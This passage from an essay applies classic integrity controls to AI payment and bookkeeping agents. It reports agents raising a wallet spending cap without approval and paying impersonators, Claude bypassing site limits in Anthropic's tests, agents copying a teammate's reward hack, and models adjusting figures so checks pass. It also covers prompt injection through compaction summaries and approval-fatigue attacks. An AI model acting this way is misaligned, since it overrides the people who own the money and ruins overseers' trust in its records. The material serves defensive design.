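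Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, argue that many losses are of this kind. A seller can have the right web domain and payment address, deliver a real service and still charge too much, and identity checks won't detect it. Six of the twenty kinds of fraud in their benchmark involve a seller that is who it claims to be. They also found that reviewing one payment by hand costs about a dollar, 143 times the median payment of $0.007. A company can afford that for a €4,800 invoice but not for each of the thousands of tiny purchases an agent makes.

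Simple automatic checks could prevent many of these losses. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), repeat charges and prices above the seller's list price accounted for 112 of 141 recorded scam events. A program can detect both by comparing each charge with past receipts and the price list. Without these checks, the outcome depends heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time.

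### When a summary replaces the user's words

Few agents carry signed mandates. Systems such as Progent instead derive what the agent may do from the user's request, so they have to identify which words the user wrote. Long sessions make this difficult because of compaction, in which the surrounding software replaces the earlier turns with a model-written summary when a conversation nearly fills the context window.

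Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every time, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a message from the user. The summary may quote documents and emails, so a permission system that reads it may treat a stranger's text as the user's request.

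Progent wrote a new policy for each request in these experiments, because an agent with one fixed policy completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when the policy was rewritten. Progent guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval, but this gives no protection when each request starts a new policy. In one test, the user had already stated whom to pay, and a notice planted by an attacker gave a different account as plain information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. With a leading model writing the summary, the new policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy writer and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

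The summarising models usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data. Fei and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every system that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let *p_L* be the chance that the system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and *p_A* the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

*p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)*

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If a thief writes a notice exactly as the landlord would, the distance is 0. A system that accepts 90% of the landlord's notices will then also accept 90% of the thief's, however good its model is.

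Their remedy lets the agent keep reading the summary but has the permission system read only the user's messages. The software tags these messages with a cryptographic code when they arrive and copies them word for word through each compaction. Before writing a policy, the permission system checks that the messages are genuine, complete and in the original order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or leave out a cancellation. If a check fails, the system blocks all of the agent's actions.

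No attack succeeded in 40 test runs with this remedy, and it withstood eight adaptive attacks. The remedy can't help when the user lets a document specify the payee, as in "pay the account on the invoice", unless the system can authenticate the document's source.

### Who may change the limits

Limits are useful only if the agent can't change them. The first half of Clark and Wilson's rule E4 lets only the people who certify procedures change the lists of permissions, which makes the control mandatory. On an ordinary computer, access control is usually discretionary, meaning that a file's owner can change who else may use it. Under E4, the clerk can't gain the right to release payments by editing the list, and neither can a program that runs with the clerk's permissions.

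In *I-HITL* (2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale tested whether agents respect such a limit. They gave an agent access to the user's email and to a real digital wallet with a small daily spending cap. Raising the cap required the user's approval, but the agent could also reach the approval channel. They instructed the agent to act only on the user's requests and to treat emails as data. They ran each of three experiments 20 times on each of ten models.

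| Task | Attacker | Models that raised the cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices that together exceed the cap | None | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the same invoices | Sends an email encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Impersonates the user by email and asks for money | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

In the first experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 never raised the cap. It paid what it could and told the user about the remaining invoices. Some of the nine models that raised the cap did so in only one run of 20, and the user's request to pay all the invoices gave the models a reason to raise it. More capable models were not consistently better. The attacker's email made two models less likely to raise the cap, because they recognised it as a prompt injection and asked the user instead. In the third experiment, newer Gemini, GPT and Claude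 models largely resisted, and Qwen and DeepSeek models made most of the payments.

The wallet had a rule like E4, but the rule failed because the wallet did not meet E3. It identified the user by something the agent could obtain. Circle, which makes the wallet, has since added a warning against this set-up to its documentation.

Breckenridge and colleagues also proved that no approval procedure is secure if the person and the payment service have no shared secret beforehand and every message between them passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent sees everything the person sees and can send anything the person could send, so the service can't tell a real approval from a fake one.

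A separate trusted device solves the problem only if it has protected links to both the person and the service. On each link, the device must be able to either send or receive something that the agent can't read or forge. A physical button that only the person can press is enough for the link to the person. For the link to the service, the device can prove that its signing key was created in secure hardware. The researchers concluded that common methods such as authenticator apps don't meet these conditions, and built a phone app that does. The app can't ensure that the person reads a request before approving it.

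Agents have also bypassed restrictions outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on what it could reach online or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

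A mandate would not have prevented these actions, because a public web form doesn't require one. A site that accepts forms from anyone also can't detect whether a person wanted a form sent, so Anthropic, which ran the agent, had to identify the cases and tell the agencies.

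## Separation of duty among people and models

A mandate can show that a manager allowed a €4,800 payment, and the ledger can record the payment correctly, even if the supplier never sent the goods. The company's records then agree with each other but not with the facts, so they lack external consistency. A computer can't check external consistency directly because it has only data. It can compare the invoice with the delivery record, but somebody entered that record, and a false entry looks the same as a true one.

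Clark and Wilson's answer was separation of duty, which means splitting an operation so that no single person can complete it alone. Their example was a purchase in four steps:

1. Authorise the purchase order.
2. Record the arrival of the goods.
3. Record the arrival of the invoice.
4. Authorise the payment.

Someone who can do all four steps can order from a fictitious company, record a delivery that never came, enter an invoice they wrote themselves, and pay it. Every program runs as certified and the books balance. The only discrepancy is that the warehouse holds fewer goods than the records show. If a different person does each step, the fraud should fail at step 2, because the person who receives goods sees that nothing has arrived.

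An agent can bring the four steps back together. Suppose the company's agent orders supplies, marks them as delivered when a delivery notice arrives by email, reads the invoices and pays them. A dishonest supplier could send a delivery notice and an invoice but no goods, and all the agent's records would match.

### Who certifies the split

Clark and Wilson's rule C3 requires responsible people to certify that the list of access triples separates duties properly. The computer can enforce any list, including one that lets the same clerk record deliveries and release payments, so people have to judge whether the list divides the work sensibly.

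The second half of rule E4 forbids anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve a payment program that sends money to their own account and then run it. The rule requires someone else to run the program, but an unsuspecting manager might still do so. The protection therefore also depends on users noticing wrong results.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system for agents that extend themselves by writing programs, and the system follows a similar principle. In its pattern for building software, one agent builds a program and another runs it. The second agent identifies the program by a digest and can't change it, so it runs exactly what the first agent built. L3M always requires a person for certain approvals, but the two-agent pattern is optional.

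### Rules that depend on who did the earlier steps

The simplest way to separate duties is to give each role fixed procedures, but Nash and Poland thought this too rigid for cases such as their purchasing department. They proposed letting a user perform a step on an invoice if the user has permission for that type of step and has done no other step on the same invoice. To enforce this, the system stores with each invoice the name of the person who did each step.

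Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, described a notation for such rules, called transaction control expressions. To issue a cheque, a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and another clerk issues the cheque:

```
prepare • clerk;
approve • supervisor;
issue   • clerk;
```

As each step takes place, the system replaces the role with a name. After Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the expression reads:

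```
prepare • Tom;
approve • Dick;
issue   • clerk;
```

Tom is a clerk, but the system won't let him issue the cheque for a voucher he prepared, because everyone named in an expression must be different. Harry can issue it, and Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other people prepared.

A voucher has only a few steps, so the system can store its whole history, including who performed each step. An account may have hundreds of debits, far more than the company has clerks. Sandhu therefore allowed programs to change an account only as a side effect of a step on a voucher, where the system can check who performed the other steps.

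A supervisor may prepare a voucher for an absent clerk, but then can't approve it. If the other supervisors are out when a clerk returns, the clerk can take over responsibility for the preparation so that the supervisor can approve the voucher. Nash and Poland described the same procedure and warned that without it, staff would borrow each other's passwords. The procedure protects the company only if the clerk checks the voucher first.

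History-based rules also appear in systems that supply agents with information. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of approved documents in which nobody can approve a version they wrote, even with a reviewer's permissions. The rule applies only if an organisation turns on the store's governed mode. By default, the store approves new documents automatically.

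### A device that broke the rules

Nash and Poland also examined the RGL250, a sealed hand-held device that financial institutions used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in an instruction, and two officers checked it on the device's screen and approved it. The device then computed an eight-digit code that let the recipient confirm that the instruction was genuine and unaltered. One officer had to come from the Green team and the other from the Yellow team, and managers chose each day's officers.

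The clerk never logged in, which broke Clark and Wilson's rule E3. The device also let officers approve instructions they had typed in themselves. Yet several thousand of these devices were in use, and auditors accepted them. Nash and Poland explained that the officers answered personally for the accuracy of the clerk's work, so the clerk's identity mattered little.

An AI agent could take the clerk's place on the same terms, preparing payments without being trusted, as long as two accountable people checked each one on a screen the agent couldn't alter.

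### The chance of collusion

Separation of duty assumes that the people involved don't conspire. Clark and Wilson recommended choosing at random who performs each step, so that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance". Suppose a company has 20 staff, two of whom are conspiring, and it picks two different people at random for two steps of a payment. The chance that it picks both conspirators is

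*2/20 × 1/19 = 1/190*

or about 0.5%. In a team of four, it would be 1 in 6.

If the company makes 190 payments a week, a 1 in 190 chance still gives the conspirators about one opportunity a week. If they can see the assignments in advance, they can wait for a payment assigned to both of them. The company should therefore choose the second person only after the first has finished. A conspirator who has just entered a false invoice then has a 1 in 19 chance of getting the other as approver, and otherwise the invoice goes to an honest colleague.

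### Are two models two persons?

Sandhu also considered programs that make the decisions themselves. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, and a rule that no single programmer could modify all three. Others had argued that one program could do all three steps, as long as its programmer didn't use it in production. By Sandhu's standard, two agents running the same model don't separate duties, even if one is prompted to act as a clerk and the other as an approver, because the same developer trained both.

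*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites an example from Microsoft's guidance in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also relays a warning that agents can evade the ban on approving their own requests by routing them through each other. Even without such evasion, a second agent helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

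Suppose each of two models wrongly approves a bad invoice with probability *p*. Let *X* be 1 if the first model fails and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the same for the second. The probability that both fail is the mean of *XY*, which equals the product of the two means plus the covariance. Each mean is *p* and each variance is *p(1 − p)*. If the correlation between the failures is *ρ*, the covariance is *ρp(1 − p)*, so

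*P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

With *p* = 1%, the results are:

| Correlation *ρ* | Both models fail | Out of 10,000 bad invoices, approved by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | About 50 |
| 1 (identical) | 1% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes two models eleven times as likely to fail together as independent models. An invoice that fools the first model will also fool the second with probability *p + ρ(1 − p)*, which is about 50% at a correlation of 0.5.

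Models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are correlations between the sizes of forecasting errors, so they can't be put directly into the formula, but they suggest that models from different developers are much less independent of each other than people are.

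The similarity isn't always predictable from who made the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. A better model reduces *p* but may raise *ρ*, which would cost the company part of the benefit of a second check.

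Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often didn't select it.

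None of these studies tested models on forged invoices, so the correlation between failures of a company's payment checks is unknown. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) recommends giving monitors independent sources of information, so that a thief has to corrupt a source, not just persuade a model. For the €4,800 invoice, one check could read the email while another used only the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record.

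### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Agents that work together can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

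When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which the software labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The instructions and the model were the same in both cases.

One experiment separated duties, as a company might, by adding a reviewer. The reviewer used the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the workers who saw it then cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

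Correcting the record afterwards, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cut copying only from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the software accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so copying isn't inevitable. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates don't predict how payment agents would behave. But an agent that reads the payment history could find an invoice that a colleague paid without a delivery record and might take the "paid" label as permission to do the same.

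### Who can act alone

Two approvals may also come from one source of control. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose a method for finding out which parties can cause an action without anyone else's help. They group components into trust domains. Components belong to the same domain if one party administers them, updates them or holds their keys, or if a single compromise would affect them all. The analysis has three steps:

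1. Choose one action, such as a particular bank transfer.
2. List every way it could happen, including through software updates, password recovery and maintenance access.
3. For each way, list the trust domains it needs, and keep the smallest sets.

A group *X* can cause the action when *Req(w) ⊆ X* for at least one route *w*, where *Req(w)* is the set of domains that *w* needs.

One of their examples is an agent that makes a bank transfer through a policy service, a payment interface and a ledger. If one party administers all four components, that party can cause the transfer alone, even though it passes through several checks. If someone else controls the final check and its updates, neither party can cause the transfer alone, although the system diagram looks the same.

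In another example, two of three people must approve a payment. If one service can reset all three people's credentials, whoever controls that service can supply both approvals. The company with the invoice agent could create this problem by accident if it sends its managers' password resets to a mailbox that the agent reads.

The method also finds routes that avoid the normal checks. In one example, producing a signature with a signing device normally requires both the client and the device's controller, but anyone who can install maintenance firmware on the device can sign alone. Wu and colleagues work for Havenlon, a security company, and applied the method to the company's protocol. The ordinary route in that protocol needs five trust domains, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three.

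The result covers only the listed routes, and the examples are models of systems, not observations of real ones. The method also doesn't measure whether separate domains make the same mistakes. Two models run by different companies would count as two domains, even though the same forged invoice might fool both.

### A person as the second approver

A person can walk to the warehouse or phone the supplier, which a second model with the same records can't do. Whether they will do it depends partly on how often the agent's actions need their approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

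According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The website Hyrax reports a test with dangerous commands in which human testers caught 13.6% and an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

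If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, using both would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11% to 9.5%. Anthropic benefits when its agent runs for longer without interruption, and software developers may be less careful with commands than accountants are with payments. But other research also found that people approve harmful actions:

- In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some users wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. The agent carried out 148 actions that went too far under these rules, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.
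- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions had gone ahead without a prompt because of automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

The wording and timing of the request seem to matter. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them and 3% of its permission prompts. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command because it describes a whole piece of work, but users may also reject a plan just to improve it.

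*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one, but one who gets five hundred is likely to approve a harmful request near the end. For the invoice agent, gates could handle routine payments and send a person only the unusual ones, such as those with a new bank account or no delivery record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing reviewers with the right expertise, and monitoring for careless approvals.

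A thief may deliberately try to wear out the reviewer, for example by sending hundreds of slightly irregular invoices before the forged one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. The company could limit how many requests each person handles in a day and hold the rest until the next day.

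The approval form can also require the approver to enter a fact instead of just clicking. If the approver must enter how many boxes arrived and the form doesn't show how many the company ordered, they have to count the boxes or ask someone who did. The count is evidence from the warehouse, which neither the agent nor the supplier's email can provide.

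## Verification procedures and audit logs

Counting the boxes from one delivery can stop one bad payment, while an integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks all the books together, usually at the end of a month, and can find errors in payments that nobody questioned at the time. In practice, the accountant first checks that the ledger balances. Only the second step, comparing the ledger with outside evidence such as the bank's statement and a count of the goods in the warehouse, tests external consistency.

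### Balancing and reconciling

Accountants call this comparison with outside evidence "reconciliation". The figures often differ for innocent reasons. If the bank hasn't yet processed the €4,800 payment, the company's ledger shows €15,200 in the bank but the statement still shows €20,000. The accountant lists the €4,800 as outstanding and checks the next month that it has left the account. A payment that stays outstanding for months needs investigation, because it may never have been made.

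The table shows which checks would find six kinds of wrong payment.

| Wrong payment | Does the ledger balance? | Does the bank statement agree? | Does the stock count agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program reduces the bank balance but not the debt to the supplier | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sends €8,400 and records €4,800 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| The agent sends €4,800 twice and records it once | Yes | **No** | Yes |
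| The agent pays for goods that never arrived but that somebody recorded as delivered | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The agent sends €4,800 to a thief and records it as paid to the supplier | Yes | Yes, if the accountant compares only dates and amounts | Yes |
| The agent pays €4,800 for goods that the supplier lists at €4,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accountant can catch the forged invoice in the fifth row by comparing the account numbers on the statement with the supplier master file, unless the thief's number is already in that file. If the accountant misses it, the company learns of the theft when the real supplier asks for its money. The company would find out sooner if it asked suppliers each month what they think it owes them. Catching the overcharge in the last row requires a comparison with the price list. A stock count can't detect a payment for services that nobody provided.

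Even a successful IVP finds the error after the money has gone. If a company reconciles monthly, a thief may have several weeks to empty the account, so a company whose agent pays bills unattended has good reason to compare its ledger with the bank's records every day.

### The log as protected data

A failed IVP shows that something is wrong but not which transaction caused it. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders and updates the ledger. If the final ledger is wrong, the agent may have looked up the wrong terms, miscalculated an adjustment, dropped an invoice, or applied every later decision to the wrong record.

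Clark and Wilson's rule C4 requires every transformation procedure (TP) to write to an append-only log, which is meant to answer this question. For the €4,800 payment, the log entry might include the user, the program and its version, the invoice and purchase order, and both balances before and after the payment.

The log is a constrained data item (CDI), so reviewers must confirm that the procedures that write to it can add entries but not change or delete them. A clerk who finds a mistake adds a correcting entry and leaves the original in place.

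One common way to make tampering visible is to store with each entry *eᵢ* a digest that also depends on the digest before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the digests, so the company should keep a copy of the latest digest where the log's administrator can't change it.

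With the log, an IVP can also start from last month's balances, apply every logged transaction in order, and compare the result with the ledger. A difference means something changed the ledger without a log entry, as when an administrator edits the data directly.

### Reconstructing a model's step

An auditor can usually reproduce what an ordinary program did by running the same version on the same input. A language model may answer differently each time, and its provider may withdraw the version that the company used. The log therefore has to contain what the model actually produced. For the €4,800 invoice, it would need:

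- the exact model version, its settings and its standing instructions
- everything the model had read by that point, including the clerk's request, the email, the results of earlier tool calls, and any summary that had replaced older messages
- the tool call it proposed, with the exact account number and amount
- the gate's decision, the version of the rule it applied, and the records it checked
- any person's approval, with what the approval screen displayed

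COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) asks for most of the first three. COSO is a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies, and companies widely use its framework to design their internal controls. Its guidance says a process should keep prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, and model and configuration versions, with more detail where the control needs more explanation.

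The log should hold the email's source code, because a printout would not show the line hidden in white text. An investigator with a complete record can rerun the step several times with the line and several times without it. If the money goes to the thief only when the line is present, the line almost certainly caused the payment. Biba's audit policy could show only that untrusted text had reached the ledger. A signed mandate shows what the manager allowed, but not why the agent chose a particular payee.

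Asking a model why it made a payment is no substitute for an audit log, because its answer is also generated text and may not match what led to the payment. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes a task in which Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with the firm's general ledger. Both showed zero, and the model reported that they agreed. But the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of these costs as ordinary expenses, so they were missing from both totals. The model had never opened the document that said how to treat such costs. Its final answer didn't mention this, but the record of its 41 tool calls showed it.

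Models' citations can also be unreliable. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to turn invoices, contracts and bank statements into ledger entries and cite the supporting documents. Among Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts, 52% cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction to cite carefully cut that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents cut it by 26.4 points. An auditor following the model's citations would often have checked a correct entry against the wrong documents.

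### Who writes the log

A log written by the agent is no more trustworthy than the agent. If an agent reads "Finance has approved the new account" in a forged email, it may log the approval, and the entry will look genuine. In Clark and Wilson's terms, text from the agent is unconstrained data, so it can't go into a CDI as fact. Developers and researchers have also reported agents interfering with records or monitoring of their own work.

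The software that carries out tool calls should write the audit log entries, using credentials that the agent can't reach. It should record each proposed call before running it, so that the log still shows the call if a crash interrupts it. The agent's account of its reasons can go in a separate field labeled as the agent's statement.

This doesn't help if the agent can act by a route that the logging software doesn't cover. The company can look for such gaps by comparing its log with records kept by someone else. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) tests this on the cost of AI services by checking a company's usage log against the provider's bill. Its simulations included unlogged use equal to as much as 8% of the logged amount, some late usage moved into the next billing period, and a 3% overcharge on one item.

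The comparison first removed differences due to prices, timing and unused capacity the company had paid for. The remaining difference matched the unlogged use to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill, and the method found the overcharge exactly. An agent running outside the log would add to the bill, though the bill would not show what the agent did. For payments, the bank's statement gives more detail, and each transfer on it should have a matching log entry.

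### Models that keep a company's books

An agent that both posts entries and reconciles them can make a failed check pass. In the second row of the table, the agent sent €8,400 and recorded €4,800, so the bank statement is €3,600 lower than the ledger. If the agent then records €3,600 of bank charges, the ledger still balances and now agrees with the statement. Accountants call an entry made only to close a gap a "plug". The plug destroys the evidence that the IVP was supposed to produce.

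AccountingBench, published in 2025 by the New York AI company Penrose, is the best-known early test of models as bookkeepers. Models closed a real software company's books each month for a year, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but later drifted by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Errors of 1% a month, all in the same direction, would compound to only 12.7% in a year, so the models must have made larger errors in later months.

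Some models recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct them and gave up. Clark and Wilson's rules would not have helped at that point, because they provide no way to repair invalid data.

Verification is harder when an agent works over many months and has to rely on its own notes. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a model runs a simulated company's finances and loses its conversation history at the end of each month, keeping only the notes it has saved. If a real agent worked this way and noted that the March accounts agreed with the bank's records, the April session should check that against the system's log, because the note records only what the March session claimed.

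The newer experiments test better models on shorter tasks and give more insight into forced balances. In Tumpati and colleagues' benchmark, some sets of documents contain contradictions, such as an invoice with the wrong total. In those cases, the model should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. On the sets without contradictions, the best of six models produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time.

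The researchers then gave three models a check. An ordinary program added up each model's entries, told the model how far its balance sheet differed from them, and let it revise its answer once. Correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models also became worse at identifying contradictory documents:

| Model | Change in contradictions correctly identified | Out of 23 cases |
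|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points | 3 fewer |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | 4 fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | 12 fewer |

The first two falls involve few cases, and the first is not statistically significant. The third is hard to dismiss. When a model had missed a contradiction in the documents, the check showed it a difference between the figures, and it focused on removing that difference instead of on whether the documents agreed. This could happen without any intent to deceive, and the result for the company would resemble a plug, a balance sheet that balances but rests on documents whose contradictions should have stopped the work.

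For four of the six models, adding up the model's entries with ordinary software gave the correct balance sheet 26 to 41 percentage points more often than using the model's own totals. This suggests the company would do better to let the model propose entries and have a program compute the totals.

A benchmark by Benchek and colleagues at Mercor, built with the finance software firm Ramp, is harder and tested stronger models. It has 160 tasks set at the month-end of ten fictional companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. The researchers chose tasks that earlier leading models did badly on, so the results overstate how often a model would fail at routine bookkeeping. Stronger models have also appeared since.

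None of the 74 sampled failures by the three best models came from misusing a tool. The models usually found the right documents and then drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Fable 5, for example, accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Because the error was not arithmetic, an IVP that only checks totals would have passed the entry. Running the models in software that validated their tool calls raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points.

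To keep a plug out of the ledger, the company should run the IVP as a separate program that can read the ledger but not change it, and send unexplained differences to a person. A gate can also reject any correcting entry that lacks a document from outside the company. The €3,600 of bank charges would then need a charge notice from the bank.

### What accountants and auditors asked for in 2026

COSO published the most detailed requirements in February 2026. Its starting point is that an AI system's outputs are claims that need evidence. For systems that post transactions automatically, it recommends that companies:

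- keep full audit trails for postings that no person reviews
- separate the people who configure the system from those who review its work
- require several people to approve any change to the threshold for automatic posting, and sample the results afterwards
- periodically redo reconciliations by hand

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. If an AI system matches entries to documents and a manager approves the entries using only the system's output, the company is relying on the AI. It then has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sampling, and keep the evidence. If a person repeats the matching on all the entries or a sample, the company may need less evidence.

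In COSO's example, a reconciliation agent posts an entry automatically if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a forged invoice that copies a real supplier's name and purchase order could match very well. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the policy exceptions, such as a rule that sends any new bank account to a person.

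COSO's guidance is not law, and regulators have so far written few rules specifically for AI. Thomson Reuters reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in June 2026 that the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive rules. The commission's staff pointed companies to existing frameworks such as COSO's. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) consulted more than 240 people at eight roundtables on auditors' use of AI (*Technology Quality Management Roundtables*, 2026). But according to the audit firm RSM (2026), neither the IAASB nor the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, had issued a binding auditing standard specific to AI by mid-2026. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reports that the PCAOB has asked for public comment on how its standards should change.

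*AI for ICFR* (2026), from the audit firm Crowe, distinguishes agents whose every output a person approves from agents that people only monitor. When a person approves every output, auditors look for the reviewer's sign-off or repeated work. When people only monitor the agent, auditors look for logs of exceptions, records of who set the thresholds and how they changed, and proof that somebody dealt with alerts promptly. RSM, another audit firm, advises that before signing a contract, companies secure the right to their vendors' model versions for as long as they must keep audit records. In a spring 2026 survey of audit partners, described in Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 26% cited insufficient documentation of AI models, assumptions and decision logic.

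A binding rule that isn't specific to AI already affects the invoice agent. PCAOB (2025) explains that, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form. They must understand where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then carry out tests. A bank statement that the agent downloaded and saved is an example. If the agent could have altered the file, a match with the ledger is poor evidence, and the accountant should get the statement directly from the bank.

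## Certifying a procedure that is a learned policy

So far, ordinary programs have written to the company's ledger, even when a model proposed the entry. Suppose the company has a trained model post invoices directly. The model reads the emailed invoice for €4,800, decides which accounts to change, and changes them. The model is then a transformation procedure (TP), so Clark and Wilson's certification rules apply to it. It is also a learned policy, meaning a decision procedure that comes from training.

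To certify it, reviewers would need:

- a specification that states what a correct posting is
- evidence that the model posts correctly from every valid state of the books (rule C2)
- evidence that it makes a valid change, or none, for every possible email (rule C5)
- a fresh certificate after every change to the model

### Why a trained model strains these demands

A reviewer can compare a payment program with its specification line by line. Nobody writes down the rules that a trained model follows, so the reviewer can only specify results. It is easy to state that the ledger must balance and that the account must match the supplier master file, but much harder to state exactly when "consulting, phase 2" describes work that somebody did. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification, so a guarantee is only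 as good as the check that the evaluator chose. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) separates proving that an output meets a stated condition from proving that it is right about the world, and attempts only the first.

Rule C5 is difficult because the input is ordinary text. A reviewer can sort the possible entries in an amount field into a few cases, but an email has no such structure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text up to the length limit, so the task is practical only when a formal rule describes the permitted inputs. The company could impose such a rule by accepting only electronic invoices in a fixed format, but an ordinary program could then read most of each invoice, and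 the company would have less need for the model.

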